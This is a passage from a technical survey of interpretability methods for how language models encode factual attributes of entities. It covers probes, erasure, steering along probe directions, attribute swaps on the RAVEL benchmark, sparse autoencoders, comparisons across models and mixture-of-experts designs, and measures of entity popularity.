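| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

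A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information doesn't make the model worse at predicting words. Coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result, because erasing it lowers word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowers it by only 4. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker, because removing 738 random directions already eliminates most of the model's accuracy, and giving the labels back after erasure restores accuracy only to 73.8%.

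"Unused" here means unused after the layer where the erasure happened. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from the input and erased phrase boundaries in the middle layers, word prediction did get worse. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers but not at the end.

The model can also rebuild information after we erase it. When the words were visible, erasing coarse part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered a probe's accuracy in later layers by only 6 to 13 points. Similarly, if we erase nationality at "Davis" after layer 6 of a decoder-only model, MLPs in layers 7 to 12 may retrieve it again. A new probe at a later layer shows whether the attribute has come back. Repeating the erasure at every later layer makes recovery harder, but a nonlinear encoding could still survive.

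The opposite mistake is to attribute damage to the loss of nationality when the loss of other information caused it. With 20 countries, 20 rounds can remove up to 400 directions, which may also carry native language and birthplace. Removing random directions doesn't control for the loss of that information, and may not be a fair comparison for the size of the change either. At layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues measured a variance of 25,570 along the largest principal component and 3.83 along a direction that encodes birth year. A random direction in this 4,096-dimensional space has an average variance of at least $25{,}570/4{,}096 \approx 6.2$, so removing one would, on average, alter the states more than removing the birth-year direction. Control directions should match the probe's directions in variance as well as number.

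### Moving the state along the probe's direction

Erasure predicts only that the model will do worse. Moving the state predicts a particular new answer, which is much harder to get by accident. Suppose a linear probe predicts birth year as $\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$. To raise its prediction by $\delta$ years with the smallest possible change to the state, we add a multiple of $w$:

$$w \cdot \left(x + \frac{\delta}{\|w\|^2}\,w\right) + b = \hat{y} + \delta$$

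The probe's output must rise by $\delta$, whatever the model does. We therefore test the model by asking it when the person was born and checking whether its answer also rises by about $\delta$.

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) ran this kind of experiment on numeric properties in Llama 2 and other models. They used partial least squares regression, which finds a few directions along which the representation varies together with the target. For each property, they fitted the regression to 1,000 popular entities, using the model's own answers as labels. Then, for each of 100 new entities, they added multiples of one direction to the representation, going from large negative to large positive in 80 steps, and recorded the model's answer at each step.

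Llama 2 13B correctly gives Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. As Heinzerling and Inui moved the model's representation of Popper along the fifth birth-year direction, the answer rose through 1929, 1957 and 1968 to 2012. Moving it the opposite way lowered the answer to 1882 and then 1880. The rank correlation between the size of the edit and the answer was 0.98. The first direction is the best for decoding birth year, but it changed the answer less consistently, with a correlation of 0.91 and some negative edits producing 1619.

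Similarly, a property that is harder to decode can respond more regularly to edits. Elevation was the hardest of six properties to decode, with an $R^2$ of 0.43, while the others reached at least 0.79. But edits changed elevation more regularly than birth year, population or longitude. The average rank correlation was 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude.

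A direction that changes the answer may not be specific to the property. Edits along the birth-year direction also changed the model's answers about year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. In Llama 2 13B, the average correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. In the 7B model, these averages were much closer, at 0.65 and 0.53. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model's properties may share directions for small and large numbers in general. Some side effects are reasonable, though, because a person born 50 years later would normally also die later.

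A rank correlation also doesn't measure how much the answer changes. For Zittau, a German town, the correlation was 0.98 even though the answers ranged from 12,000 inhabitants to 7.5 billion. Plotting the change in the answer against the change the probe predicts would show how large the changes are.

Heinzerling and Inui edited five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens, including one after the name, partly because later layers can undo a smaller change. Their result shows that editing along these directions around the name affects the answer. To test the subject representation alone, one would edit only the last subject token and report which layers were edited.

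For nationality, the direction to add is the probe's weight vector for one country minus its weight vector for another, such as France minus the United States. The model's answer should then change from "American" to "French".

### A birth-year probe that decodes well and changes nothing

The birth-year probes of Emneby and colleagues show how the fitting method can decide the outcome of such a test. They gave Llama-2-7B prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19", so that the next digit is the decade, and computed the average decade under the model's probabilities. Instead of choosing a shift by hand, they took it from a second person. If $x_b$ is the state of someone born in the 1920s, $x_s$ that of someone born in the 1980s, and $v$ a direction of length 1, the edited state is

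$$\tilde{x} = x_b + (v\cdot x_s - v\cdot x_b)\,v$$

This replaces the first person's value along $v$ with the second person's and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. If the model uses $v$ for birth year, its answer should move towards the 1980s.

They compared an unpenalised probe, a ridge probe and Distributed Alignment Search (DAS). DAS adjusts $v$ by gradient descent until swaps along it have the intended effect on the model's output, and isn't trained to decode anything. The $R^2$ values in the table are calculated from the errors they reported.

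| Direction | $R^2$, same people | $R^2$, new people | Squared error after the swap | Variance along $v$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpenalised probe | 0.93 | 0.62 | 13.7 | 0.02 |
| Ridge probe | 0.75 | 0.72 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| DAS | 0.31 | not given | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Leaving the state unchanged gives an error of 13.7. The unpenalised probe therefore predicts new people's birth years fairly well from a direction that has essentially no effect on the model's answer. DAS has the largest effect and by far the lowest $R^2$.

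This is partly because the variances differ. The representations of two randomly chosen people typically differ by about 0.2 along the unpenalised direction and by about 4 along the DAS direction, so a swap along the unpenalised direction hardly alters the state. The swap is a fair test of use, because the model can't use differences too small to affect its later layers. Emneby and colleagues also ran DAS within the 100 principal components with the most weight in the unpenalised probe, and found no combination of them that changed the answer.

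As the penalty increased, the angle between the probe's direction and the DAS direction fell from 85° to 26°. Even stronger penalties made the swaps less effective again. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on the model's output rather than by decoding accuracy. In Llama-2-7B, the ridge probe was more accurate on new people, but in a small transformer they also tested, the unpenalised probe was about ten times more accurate on new data and still had almost no effect.

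Swapping along the ridge direction only partly controls the model's output. After the swap, the model's average decade was still about 2.7 decades from the target, compared with 3.7 without any change. Some of this error may come from birth years the model never learned. The same people were used to choose the penalty and to score it, but this probably makes little difference because there were only about a dozen penalties to choose from. The theory covers regression on numbers, so whether a nationality classifier behaves the same way remains to be tested.

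### Swapping one attribute and checking the others

A swap that changes the model's answer about Miles Davis's instrument might do so by making the model represent a different person. The RAVEL benchmark (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests for this by also asking about the subject's other attributes. Its subjects include 3,552 cities and 928 Nobel laureates. If we swap the countries of birth of Niels Bohr and Toni Morrison, for example, the model's answers about their other attributes should stay the same.

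1. Use other laureates to find a part $F$ of the state that seems to encode country of birth. It may be a set of neurons, a set of directions or a set of learned features.
2. Run a sentence about Morrison and store the value of $F$ at the last token of her name.
3. Ask where Bohr was born, but replace $F$ in his state with Morrison's value. The answer should change from Denmark to the United States.
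4. Make the same replacement while asking for Bohr's field, gender, birth year and award year. These answers should stay the same.

The Cause score is the share of cases in which the intended attribute changes to the other subject's value. The Iso score is the share in which the remaining attributes keep their original values. Their average is the Disentangle score:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

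Huang and colleagues compared several ways of finding $F$ in Llama2-7B, always at the last token of the name. These are the Disentangle scores for subjects and for prompts that the methods had not seen.

| Method | What it swaps | New subjects | New prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full replacement | The whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | Components that a classifier relies on | 39.5% | 39.1% |
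| Sparse autoencoder | Learned features that a classifier relies on | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | Directions whose removal most harms a probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Binary masking | Neurons chosen because swapping them changes the answer | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | Directions chosen in the same way | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | As DAS, but also trained to keep other attributes fixed | 60.1% | 65.6% |

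The scores look better than they are, partly because an intervention that did nothing would have a Disentangle score of about 50%. Its Cause score would be near 0% and its Iso score near 100%, since the benchmark generally keeps facts that the model gets right. The sparse autoencoder's Disentangle score is below that 50%, and the adversarial probe's is within about a point of it. Researchers should therefore report Cause and Iso separately. Huang and colleagues also chose each method's best layer using the test data, which inflates all the scores somewhat.

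With plain DAS, swapping a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task DAS could separate most attributes, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. The same pairs were hard to separate with all five methods that learned from labels, so the cause is probably the model's representation rather than any one method.

An attribute can also be changed at earlier layers than it can be separated from other attributes. For cities, multi-task DAS found a part of the state that could change the country fairly reliably from layer 8 of 32, but the Iso score was only about 50% at that layer and rose to 80% at layer 16. A probe for country could do well at layer 8 without showing that other attributes are still mixed in with it.

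Consistent answers can lower the Iso score. If a swap moves Paris to Japan, the model may also change the city's language to Japanese, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Country of birth and scientific field make a cleaner pair because neither determines the other.

### Evidence from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one concept, so that removing or swapping it would change only one attribute. The autoencoder that Huang and colleagues trained had 16,384 features for states with 4,096 dimensions, and the results above show little sign that these features separate attributes cleanly. Because the sum is only approximate, even replacing a state with its unedited reconstruction can change the model's output.

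Later evaluations had similar results. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026), Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) found that sparse autoencoders separate factual attributes poorly, and Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found no consistent improvement over other probing methods when using them.

Features can still help show which parts of a probe matter. *Decodability is Not Causality* examines a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, at the last token of prompts that instruct the model to answer falsely. Each feature $i$ adds $f_i d_i$ to the state, where $d_i$ is its direction and $f_i$ its strength. The paper ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$, and separately by how much a small change in $f_i$ shifts the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, although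 chance would give fewer than one.

The next step was to remove features and count how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Yet removing the features that ranked high only for the probe shifted the probe's output by 24%, compared with 5% for the features on both lists. Someone who looked only at the probe's output would have picked the wrong set as more important.

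The comparison partly favours the features on both lists, because one of those lists was already ranked by influence on the answer. The small overlap between the rankings is better evidence that a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses. Almost all the flips went one way, with 86 answers changing from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", so removing these features didn't make the model more truthful. Every answer after the edits was still either "True" or "False". This is useful to check in any of these experiments, because an edit that produces nonsense has damaged the model and reveals little about the attribute.

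### When an intervention works by an unused route

An intervention can also succeed when it changes a direction the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when an experimenter swaps values along one direction.

Take two perpendicular directions of length 1. The first, $v_{\text{disc}}$, is disconnected: it differs between trumpeters and guitarists, but no later component reads it. The second, $v_{\text{dorm}}$, is dormant: it would push the answer towards "guitar" if it changed, but it has the same value for everyone. Neither carries the instrument to the output in a normal run. Now swap along their average direction:

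$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(v_{\text{disc}} + v_{\text{dorm}})$$

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between a guitarist and Miles Davis along $v_{\text{disc}}$. Since they don't differ along $v_{\text{dorm}}$, they differ by $\Delta/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, and the swap adds

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = \frac{\Delta}{2}\,v_{\text{disc}} + \frac{\Delta}{2}\,v_{\text{dorm}}$$

If $\Delta$ is 4, the dormant direction moves by 2, which never happens in a normal run. The model may then answer "guitar", and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model stores the instrument along $v$.

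Methods such as DAS can give misleading results because they search for any direction that produces the desired answer. Makelov and colleagues showed this in a task where a model has to identify which of two people receives something. DAS found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier analysis had shown that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Similarly, when researchers edit a fact by making a small change to a model's weights, the edit may work even in a layer that never stored the fact.

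The risk is greatest inside an MLP. Its second matrix maps a large vector to a smaller one, so many directions in the large vector have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream, which includes the subject representation, is less prone to the problem. The residual stream can still contain directions that correlate with an attribute and have almost no effect, as the unpenalised birth-year probe shows. But people differed so little along that probe's direction that $\Delta$ would be small, and so would any false effect.

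Emneby and colleagues say they limit the risk by copying values from a real person's state. This avoids extreme values but doesn't fully remove the risk. The swap in the example also copies a real value, yet the combination of that value with the rest of Davis's state never occurs in a normal run.

Agreement between a regularised probe and DAS is better evidence. A dormant direction doesn't vary with the attribute, so a strongly penalised probe gives it almost no weight. If the probe's direction changes the answer nearly as well as the DAS direction, a dormant direction is unlikely to explain the DAS result. In Llama-2-7B, the error was 7.1 with the probe's direction and 6.4 with the DAS direction.

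### Matching the claim to the result

Replacing the whole subject representation with another subject's is a useful first step before testing a single direction. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have already extracted the relevant information at an earlier layer, so a failed swap along the direction at this layer would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. The claims below apply only to the tested model, layer and type of prompt.

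| Result | Permitted claim | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A probe beats its baselines on new people | The attribute is decodable | Whether the model uses it |
| An early subject state lowers extraction or accuracy | The model needs something its layers add to the subject | Whether it needs this attribute |
| Erasure does no more harm than matched random removal | There is no evidence that later layers need what was erased | Use at earlier layers, nonlinear copies and later recovery |
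| Erasure does more harm than matched random removal, and restoring the label repairs it | The output depends on this attribute or something closely related | Which of them it depends on |
| Moving the state shifts the answer by the predicted amount | The direction can control the answer | Side effects and dormant routes |
| A swap changes the attribute and leaves the others fixed | The state has a separately controllable encoding of the attribute | Whether the model normally uses that encoding |
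| The same swap also works along a regularised probe's direction | The model probably uses this encoding | Whether it also relies on other copies |

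## Comparing readings across models

If a nationality probe scores 70% in one model and 60% in another, the first model may encode nationality more clearly. Differences in vocabulary, depth, width, how the models split names into tokens, or which facts they learned can also change the scores, even if both representations are equally informative.

The table shows how much some common models differ. The chance rate is calculated for tokens drawn uniformly at random and a set of 1,154 candidate tokens, which is the average set size for GPT-2 XL in the original attributes rate measurement.

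| Model | Vocabulary | Chance rate | Layers | Five layers as a share of depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 2.3% | 48 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 128,256 | 0.9% | 16 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 0.9% | 32 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 151,936 | 0.8% | 28 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 152,064 | 0.8% | 48 | 10% |

### Putting two models on equal terms

An attribute ranked 1,000th is in the top 2% of GPT-2's vocabulary but the top 0.7% of Qwen2.5's. Dividing ranks by vocabulary size corrects for this, but overcorrects if most of Qwen2.5's additional tokens are code fragments or foreign words that would never rank above "Canada". It's safer to rank "Canada" against the same 20 country names in both models. The attributes rate has no fixed list like this, so each model needs its own baseline, computed from other subjects' candidate sets. These sets also have to be rebuilt for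 each model, because they consist of that model's tokens.

If one tokenizer keeps a name whole and another splits it into three, the second model needs attention to combine the pieces, and its nationality curve may rise later for that reason alone. One can avoid this by comparing people whose names have the same number of tokens in both models, or by plotting a separate curve for each token count. For the answers, one can keep only the countries whose first tokens are distinct in both tokenizers.

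Plotting curves by both layer number and relative depth helps compare layer positions across models, but it does not correct for interventions that cover a fixed number of layers. A five-layer knockout removes almost a third of Llama 3.2 1B and a tenth of GPT-2 XL, so we expect it to do more damage in the Llama model even if both recall facts in the same way. Repeating the knockout with a fixed share of each model's layers, such as an eighth, shows whether the conclusion depends on this difference.

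Width mostly affects probes, and larger models aren't always wider. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, while Qwen3-30B-A3B has 2,048. An unpenalised regression scored on the same 8,000 people it was trained on would explain about 51% of the variance in pure noise using Llama's states and 26% using Qwen's. Scoring on new people and choosing the penalty separately for each model removes this particular advantage. Reducing both models' states to the same number of principal components, say 500, is a further check. It can discard an attribute that a model encodes along a direction with little variance, so both the full and reduced results are worth reporting.

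Differences in the models' factual knowledge are the hardest to correct for. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on plain prompts about six relations. Accuracy rose with size from 13% to 53% in the Pythia family (160 million to 12 billion parameters) and from 28% to 64% in the Qwen3 base models (0.6 to 14 billion). Comparing only facts that both models get right helps, but one model may still assign much higher probability to the correct answers.

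*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Restoring the clean state at the last subject token had a weaker peak effect in the diffusion models. Peaks tend to be sharper for facts a model is confident about, so the paper sorted the facts into bins by the probability of the correct answer and compared the models within each bin. The diffusion models' peak was still weaker in every bin.

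For example, two models might both score 60% on facts they are confident about and 30% on the rest. If confident facts made up 80% of one model's sample and 40% of the other's, their overall scores would be 54% and 42%. Giving each confidence bin the same weight in both models removes this difference.

### The objects rate and its chance level

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* compares 17 models with between 124 million and 14 billion parameters. Five are GPT models, three are Llama 3 and five are Qwen2.5. DeepSeek made the other four by training Qwen and Llama models on the output of its R1 model, a process called distillation. The experiments use 100 CounterFact prompts with correct completions.

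The paper replaces the attributes rate with an "objects rate", which no longer requires an exact match. A token counts if its meaning is close enough to that of any candidate, according to Sentence-BERT, a model that turns text into vectors. With $T_s$ as the top 50 tokens for subject $s$ and $O_s$ as the candidate set:

$$\mathrm{OR}(s) = \frac{|\{t \in T_s : \max_{o \in O_s} \mathrm{sim}(t, o) \ge 0.7\}|}{50}$$

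Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Under this rule "purchase" matches "buy" (0.87) and "combat" matches "fight" (0.71), but "movie" narrowly fails to match "cinema" (0.68).

The looser rule gives credit for synonyms, but it also makes accidental matches more likely, and more so the more candidates there are. Let $q$ be the probability that a random token is similar enough to one random candidate. If we treat the $n$ candidates as independent, the probability that the token matches at least one of them is

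$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With exact matching in GPT-2, $q$ is 1 in 50,257, so 1,000 candidates give a chance rate of 2%. If the similarity rule raises $q$ to 1 in 2,000, the chance rate is 5% with 100 candidates, 39% with 1,000 and 63% with 2,000. The rate should grow more slowly with real candidates, which are not independent ("hockey" and "NHL" will match many of the same tokens), but adding a candidate can never lower it.

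Subtracting the score against other subjects' candidates matters for knockouts as well as for raw scores. Suppose a knockout lowers the objects rate from 60% to 40%, and the same tokens score 45% before the knockout and 38% after it against other subjects' candidates. The subject-specific part has fallen from 15 points to 2, a loss of 87%, although the raw rate fell by only a third. If the score against other subjects' candidates had instead fallen from 45% to 25%, the subject-specific part would have stayed at 15 points, because the knockout would only have replaced ordinary words with tokens that match no subject's candidates.

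### Do Qwen models recall facts through attention?

The paper's main finding is that early attention matters more in Qwen-based models than in GPT and Llama models. This finding is based on two experiments at the last-subject position.

In one study, researchers added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which makes the correct answer less likely. They then restored the clean output of attention or the MLP at a given layer and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. In most GPT and Llama models, the early MLPs had the clearest effect. In the Qwen2.5 models and the models distilled from them, early attention had a large effect too.

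The other experiment, a knockout, set five consecutive attention or MLP outputs to zero. Blocking early MLPs substantially lowered the objects rate in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and its distilled version, blocking early attention also lowered it substantially.

But an experiment the paper calls severing gave a different result. It starts from a run in which the subject's state has been restored, then replaces one sublayer's output with its output from the noisy run. The researchers did this at the layer where each module's effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored effect this removed.

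| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

The researchers argue that severing understates the role of attention, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. That could explain the low figures for attention, but not why the MLPs matter nearly as much in Qwen as in Llama.

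The results would fit together across all three experiments if early attention in Qwen helped bring the name's identity into the state and the MLPs then retrieved the attributes. Restoring clean attention would bring the identity back, and zeroing attention would remove it. In the severing experiment, the restored state already contains the name, so attention has little to add, but the MLPs still have to retrieve the attributes. *The Intrusion Pathway* offers some support, since it found that MLP updates at the subject in Qwen2.5-7B favour the subject's own attributes.

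If attention only combined the parts of a name, its effect should disappear for single-token names. The researchers repeated the restoration experiment with 100 such subjects, and the Qwen pattern remained. However, a single-token name that opens a Qwen prompt sits in the distorted first position. The position can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-2 has the same distortion and its recall still depends mainly on MLPs. Putting a newline before every prompt would show whether the position contributes.

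With one-token subjects, restoring the token immediately after the name also had a larger effect in every model. So for short names, some of the retrieval may happen one token after the position usually measured.

The difference doesn't follow model families exactly. Blocking early attention lowered the objects rate in Llama 3.2 3B, although the restoration experiment showed no clear attention effect there. GPT-2 Large showed an early attention effect in the restoration experiment. Among the distilled models, R1-Distill-Qwen 7B gave inconsistent knockout results, the 14B version depended on both early attention and early MLPs, and the Llama-based model behaved like Llama.

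No single design feature explains the pattern. Llama and Qwen both use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their parameters, and the MLP width of Qwen2.5 1.5B (8,960) lies between those of Llama 3.2 1B (8,192) and Llama 3.1 8B (14,336). The experiments are better evidence that several Qwen2.5 models need early attention at the subject's name than that attention stores the facts. The severing results make it premature to follow the paper's suggestion that people editing facts in Qwen models target attention more than MLPs.

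### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

An instruction-tuned model normally has the same tokenizer, depth and width as its base model, so most of the corrections above are unnecessary. The main remaining difference is the prompt, which may explain some of the higher attributes rates that Fierro and colleagues found in the tuned versions of LLaMA-7B.

The higher attributes rates didn't come with much better factual recall. On ParaRel, a set of paraphrased factual queries, the base model was right 71.8% of the time and the tuned versions between 69.6% and 73.6%. The version tuned on volunteer-written conversations from the Open Assistant project had the lowest accuracy but a higher attributes rate than the base model.

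Fierro and colleagues were mainly interested in consistency, or how often a model gives the same answer to different phrasings of a question. Most of the tuned models were more consistent than the base model, and they attribute this to better enrichment of the subject. Enrichment can't be the only factor, because three tuned models had higher attributes rates without being clearly more consistent. Among the tuned models, consistency correlated with how often attention extracted the answer (0.65 to 0.93 at seven of the layers from 13 to 21). The base model had one of the highest extraction rates, so tuning may improve enrichment but weaken extraction.

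Running both models on both plain text and the chat format separates the effect of tuning from that of the prompt, because any difference between the models within one format comes from their weights. Since tuning starts from the base model's weights, one can also train a probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to the tuned model. If it does much worse there than one trained on the tuned model, tuning has probably moved the encoding to other directions.

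Later studies of models' stated answers don't support a general claim that tuning improves recall. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, had models list every correct answer for a subject and relation. A base model scored 0.68 with text completion, and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.57 through its chat interface. They attribute the loss to the weights, although these two scores alone can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the format. *Memory vs. Context?* measured how often models keep to a memorised fact when the prompt contradicts it. Further training generally made keeping to the memorised fact less common in Qwen3 and more common in Ministral 3.

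Tuning may also leave the relevant information in the same place. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) patched hidden states between true and false statements about cities in Llama 3.1 8B, and found that nearly the same positions and layers changed the model's true-or-false answer in the base and tuned versions. It is therefore reasonable to compare the two versions layer by layer, but they may not encode attributes equally clearly.

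### Linearity varies with the model, the layer and the wording

LREs worked well for some relations in GPT-J and badly for others. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) examined how much this linearity depends on the model in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*. They trained a linear probe to predict the model's answer probabilities from its state before it receives the question, whereas an LRE derives its map from Jacobians. The probe is a softmax classifier over a short list of possible answers. Training minimises the KL divergence between the probe's probabilities and those the model gives when it receives both the sentence and the question. The method needs no ground-truth labels. Fitting the probe at every layer took about 40 minutes per relation, compared with about 30 minutes for an LRE at a single layer.

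Valer and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. At the middle layer, the probe matched the model's own answer about a sentence's language with an F1 of 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Gemma. For tense and truth, F1 was about 0.9 or higher in both models. Language and tense were already easy to read in early layers, while agreement on truth and subjectivity rose towards the middle.

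Their results also show how a raw comparison can exaggerate a difference. For tense, the KL divergence was 0.02 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma, more than ten times as large. But Gemma's answers are more confident, so errors increase its divergence more. A probe trained on shuffled states had a divergence of 0.57 in Llama and 1.70 in Gemma. The real probe's divergence was 4% of this baseline in Llama and 14% in Gemma, a difference of about a factor of four.

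A model that gives the same answer to everything makes the task trivial. Valer and colleagues detect this with a collapse score. With $H$ as entropy scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a bar for the average over all sentences, it is

$$\mathrm{CSS} = 1 - H(\bar{p}) + \overline{H(p)}$$

If the probabilities are identical for every sentence, the two entropies are equal and the score is 1. If the model is always certain and uses all the answers equally often, the score is 0. Gemma scored 0.91 on subjectivity, so its probe had almost no variation to predict. This measure would also be useful for nationality, where a weak model might answer "American" for nearly everyone.

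Wording mattered more in Gemma than in Llama. Asking about the language in Spanish or Italian lowered Gemma's agreement by 12.5 points on average, while in Llama only Italian had a clear effect, a drop of 6.7 points. Changing the answers from "True" and "False" to "Yes" and "No" or "Valid" and "Invalid" made little difference in Llama but a substantial one in Gemma, especially in early layers. The probe's input doesn't include the question, so rewording changes only the answers the probe has to predict. A drop in agreement therefore means the new answers are harder to read from the same state.

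The two models differ in size, width and training data, so none of these gaps can be attributed to one cause. The properties also belong to whole sentences. For facts about named entities, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, cover more models, with 28 relations in 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They fit a ridge regression from the subject's representation $s$ to the answer's representation $o$, and measure how much closer the prediction $\hat{o}$ is in direction to the right answer than the subject was:

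$$\Delta\cos = \mathbb{E}\left[\cos(\hat{o}, o) - \cos(s, o)\right]$$

Within each model, this score had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.90 with faithfulness across the relations. It doesn't depend on the vocabulary or on shared first tokens, which helps when comparing models. But if a large common component makes all of a model's states point in similar directions, $\cos(s, o)$ starts out high and leaves less room for improvement. It is therefore safer to compare how two models rank the relations than to compare their scores.

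### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent open-weight models replace the MLP in each layer with a set of smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. According to *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers and uses 8 of 128 experts per token, while GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers and uses 4 of 32. Gemma 4 26B-A4B also has an expert that is always active.

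Almost all layerwise attribute readings at the subject's name still seem to come from dense models, which have no router. Rohweder and colleagues applied their entity lens to a recent model, Qwen3.8 27B, but the closest work on mixture-of-experts models concerns the end of the prompt. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) added noise to the subject and restored the clean output of one layer's experts at the final position. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44 had the largest effect, and a single expert accounted for 51% of it. In Mixtral 8x7B, the expert they selected had no more effect than the other active one, but the pair the router chose had more effect than other pairs.

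They don't treat this as a controlled comparison of the two designs, because the two samples of facts differ. Their filters kept only facts with single-token answers where the noise had a clear effect, and 66% of the facts they checked passed in Qwen3 but only 44% in Mixtral.

Vocabulary projection, probes and patching of whole states still work in mixture-of-experts models, because the experts' combined output is added to the hidden state. Knockouts are less straightforward because removing one expert's output may cause the router to choose different experts in later layers, and an experimenter has to decide whether to allow that or hold the selection fixed. LREs have a related weakness, because a Jacobian describes small changes that don't alter the selection of experts, whereas a different person's name may go to different experts.

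The router's choice of experts can reveal where a name comes from. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) labels the experts in layer 4 of Qwen3-30B-A3B by the text that activates them. One responds to Japanese place names and surnames, and another to romanised Chinese names and places. A nationality probe in this model therefore needs another baseline, a classifier whose only input is which experts the router chose in the early layers.

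Some of these models also change the attention sublayers. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, in which three of every four layers are recurrent. A recurrent layer carries earlier text forward in a running summary, so it has no separate link from "plays" back to "Davis" that an experimenter could cut. Blocking the link in the remaining attention layers would leave the recurrent route open, so a small effect would not mean that the model had stopped using the subject's name. A fairer comparison with a standard transformer would remove the entire output of the attention or recurrent sublayer at the chosen position in both models.

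## Comparing well-known and obscure entities

Measurements also differ within a single model between people who appear many thousands of times in its training text and people who appear only a few times. If a probe finds nationality less often for the obscure people, the model may have learned fewer of their nationalities or may encode them differently. But the two groups may also differ in ways unrelated to popularity, and some measures favour famous people by design.

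### Page views, mentions and co-occurrences

Researchers usually measure popularity by Wikipedia page views, which anyone can download. Page views measure how often people look up an entity, which may not match how often it appears in a model's training text. They also don't show how well known each fact about the entity is. A head of state can have millions of page views even if almost no text mentions the instrument he plays.

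Counts from the training corpus avoid the first problem, and counting the texts that mention both the subject and the attribute also avoids the second. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, compared these measures by training 12 models with up to one billion parameters on English Wikipedia and testing them on PopQA, a set of questions about some 11,000 entities. The co-occurrence count for subject and answer tracked the largest model's accuracy better than page views or counts of the subject or the answer alone. The same was true of three models trained on broader text.

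Searching for an entity's name is an unreliable way to count its mentions. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that call the football team "the Bills" or "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also finds passages about the city and the animal. Gottesman and colleagues therefore used hyperlinks and two automatic systems to label each mention with the entity it refers to. Their method found more correct passages than string searches did for 66 to 80% of the entities they checked. At least 97% of the passages it retrieved were correct, compared with 84% for an exact search and 27% for a looser search that included nicknames. String counts are least reliable for an obscure person who shares a name with a celebrity, because most matches refer to the celebrity.

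The choice between counting by document and counting by shorter passage seems to matter less. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) counted two names as co-occurring when they appeared in the same training sequence. Counts by whole document were slightly higher, but the two counts had a correlation of 0.99.

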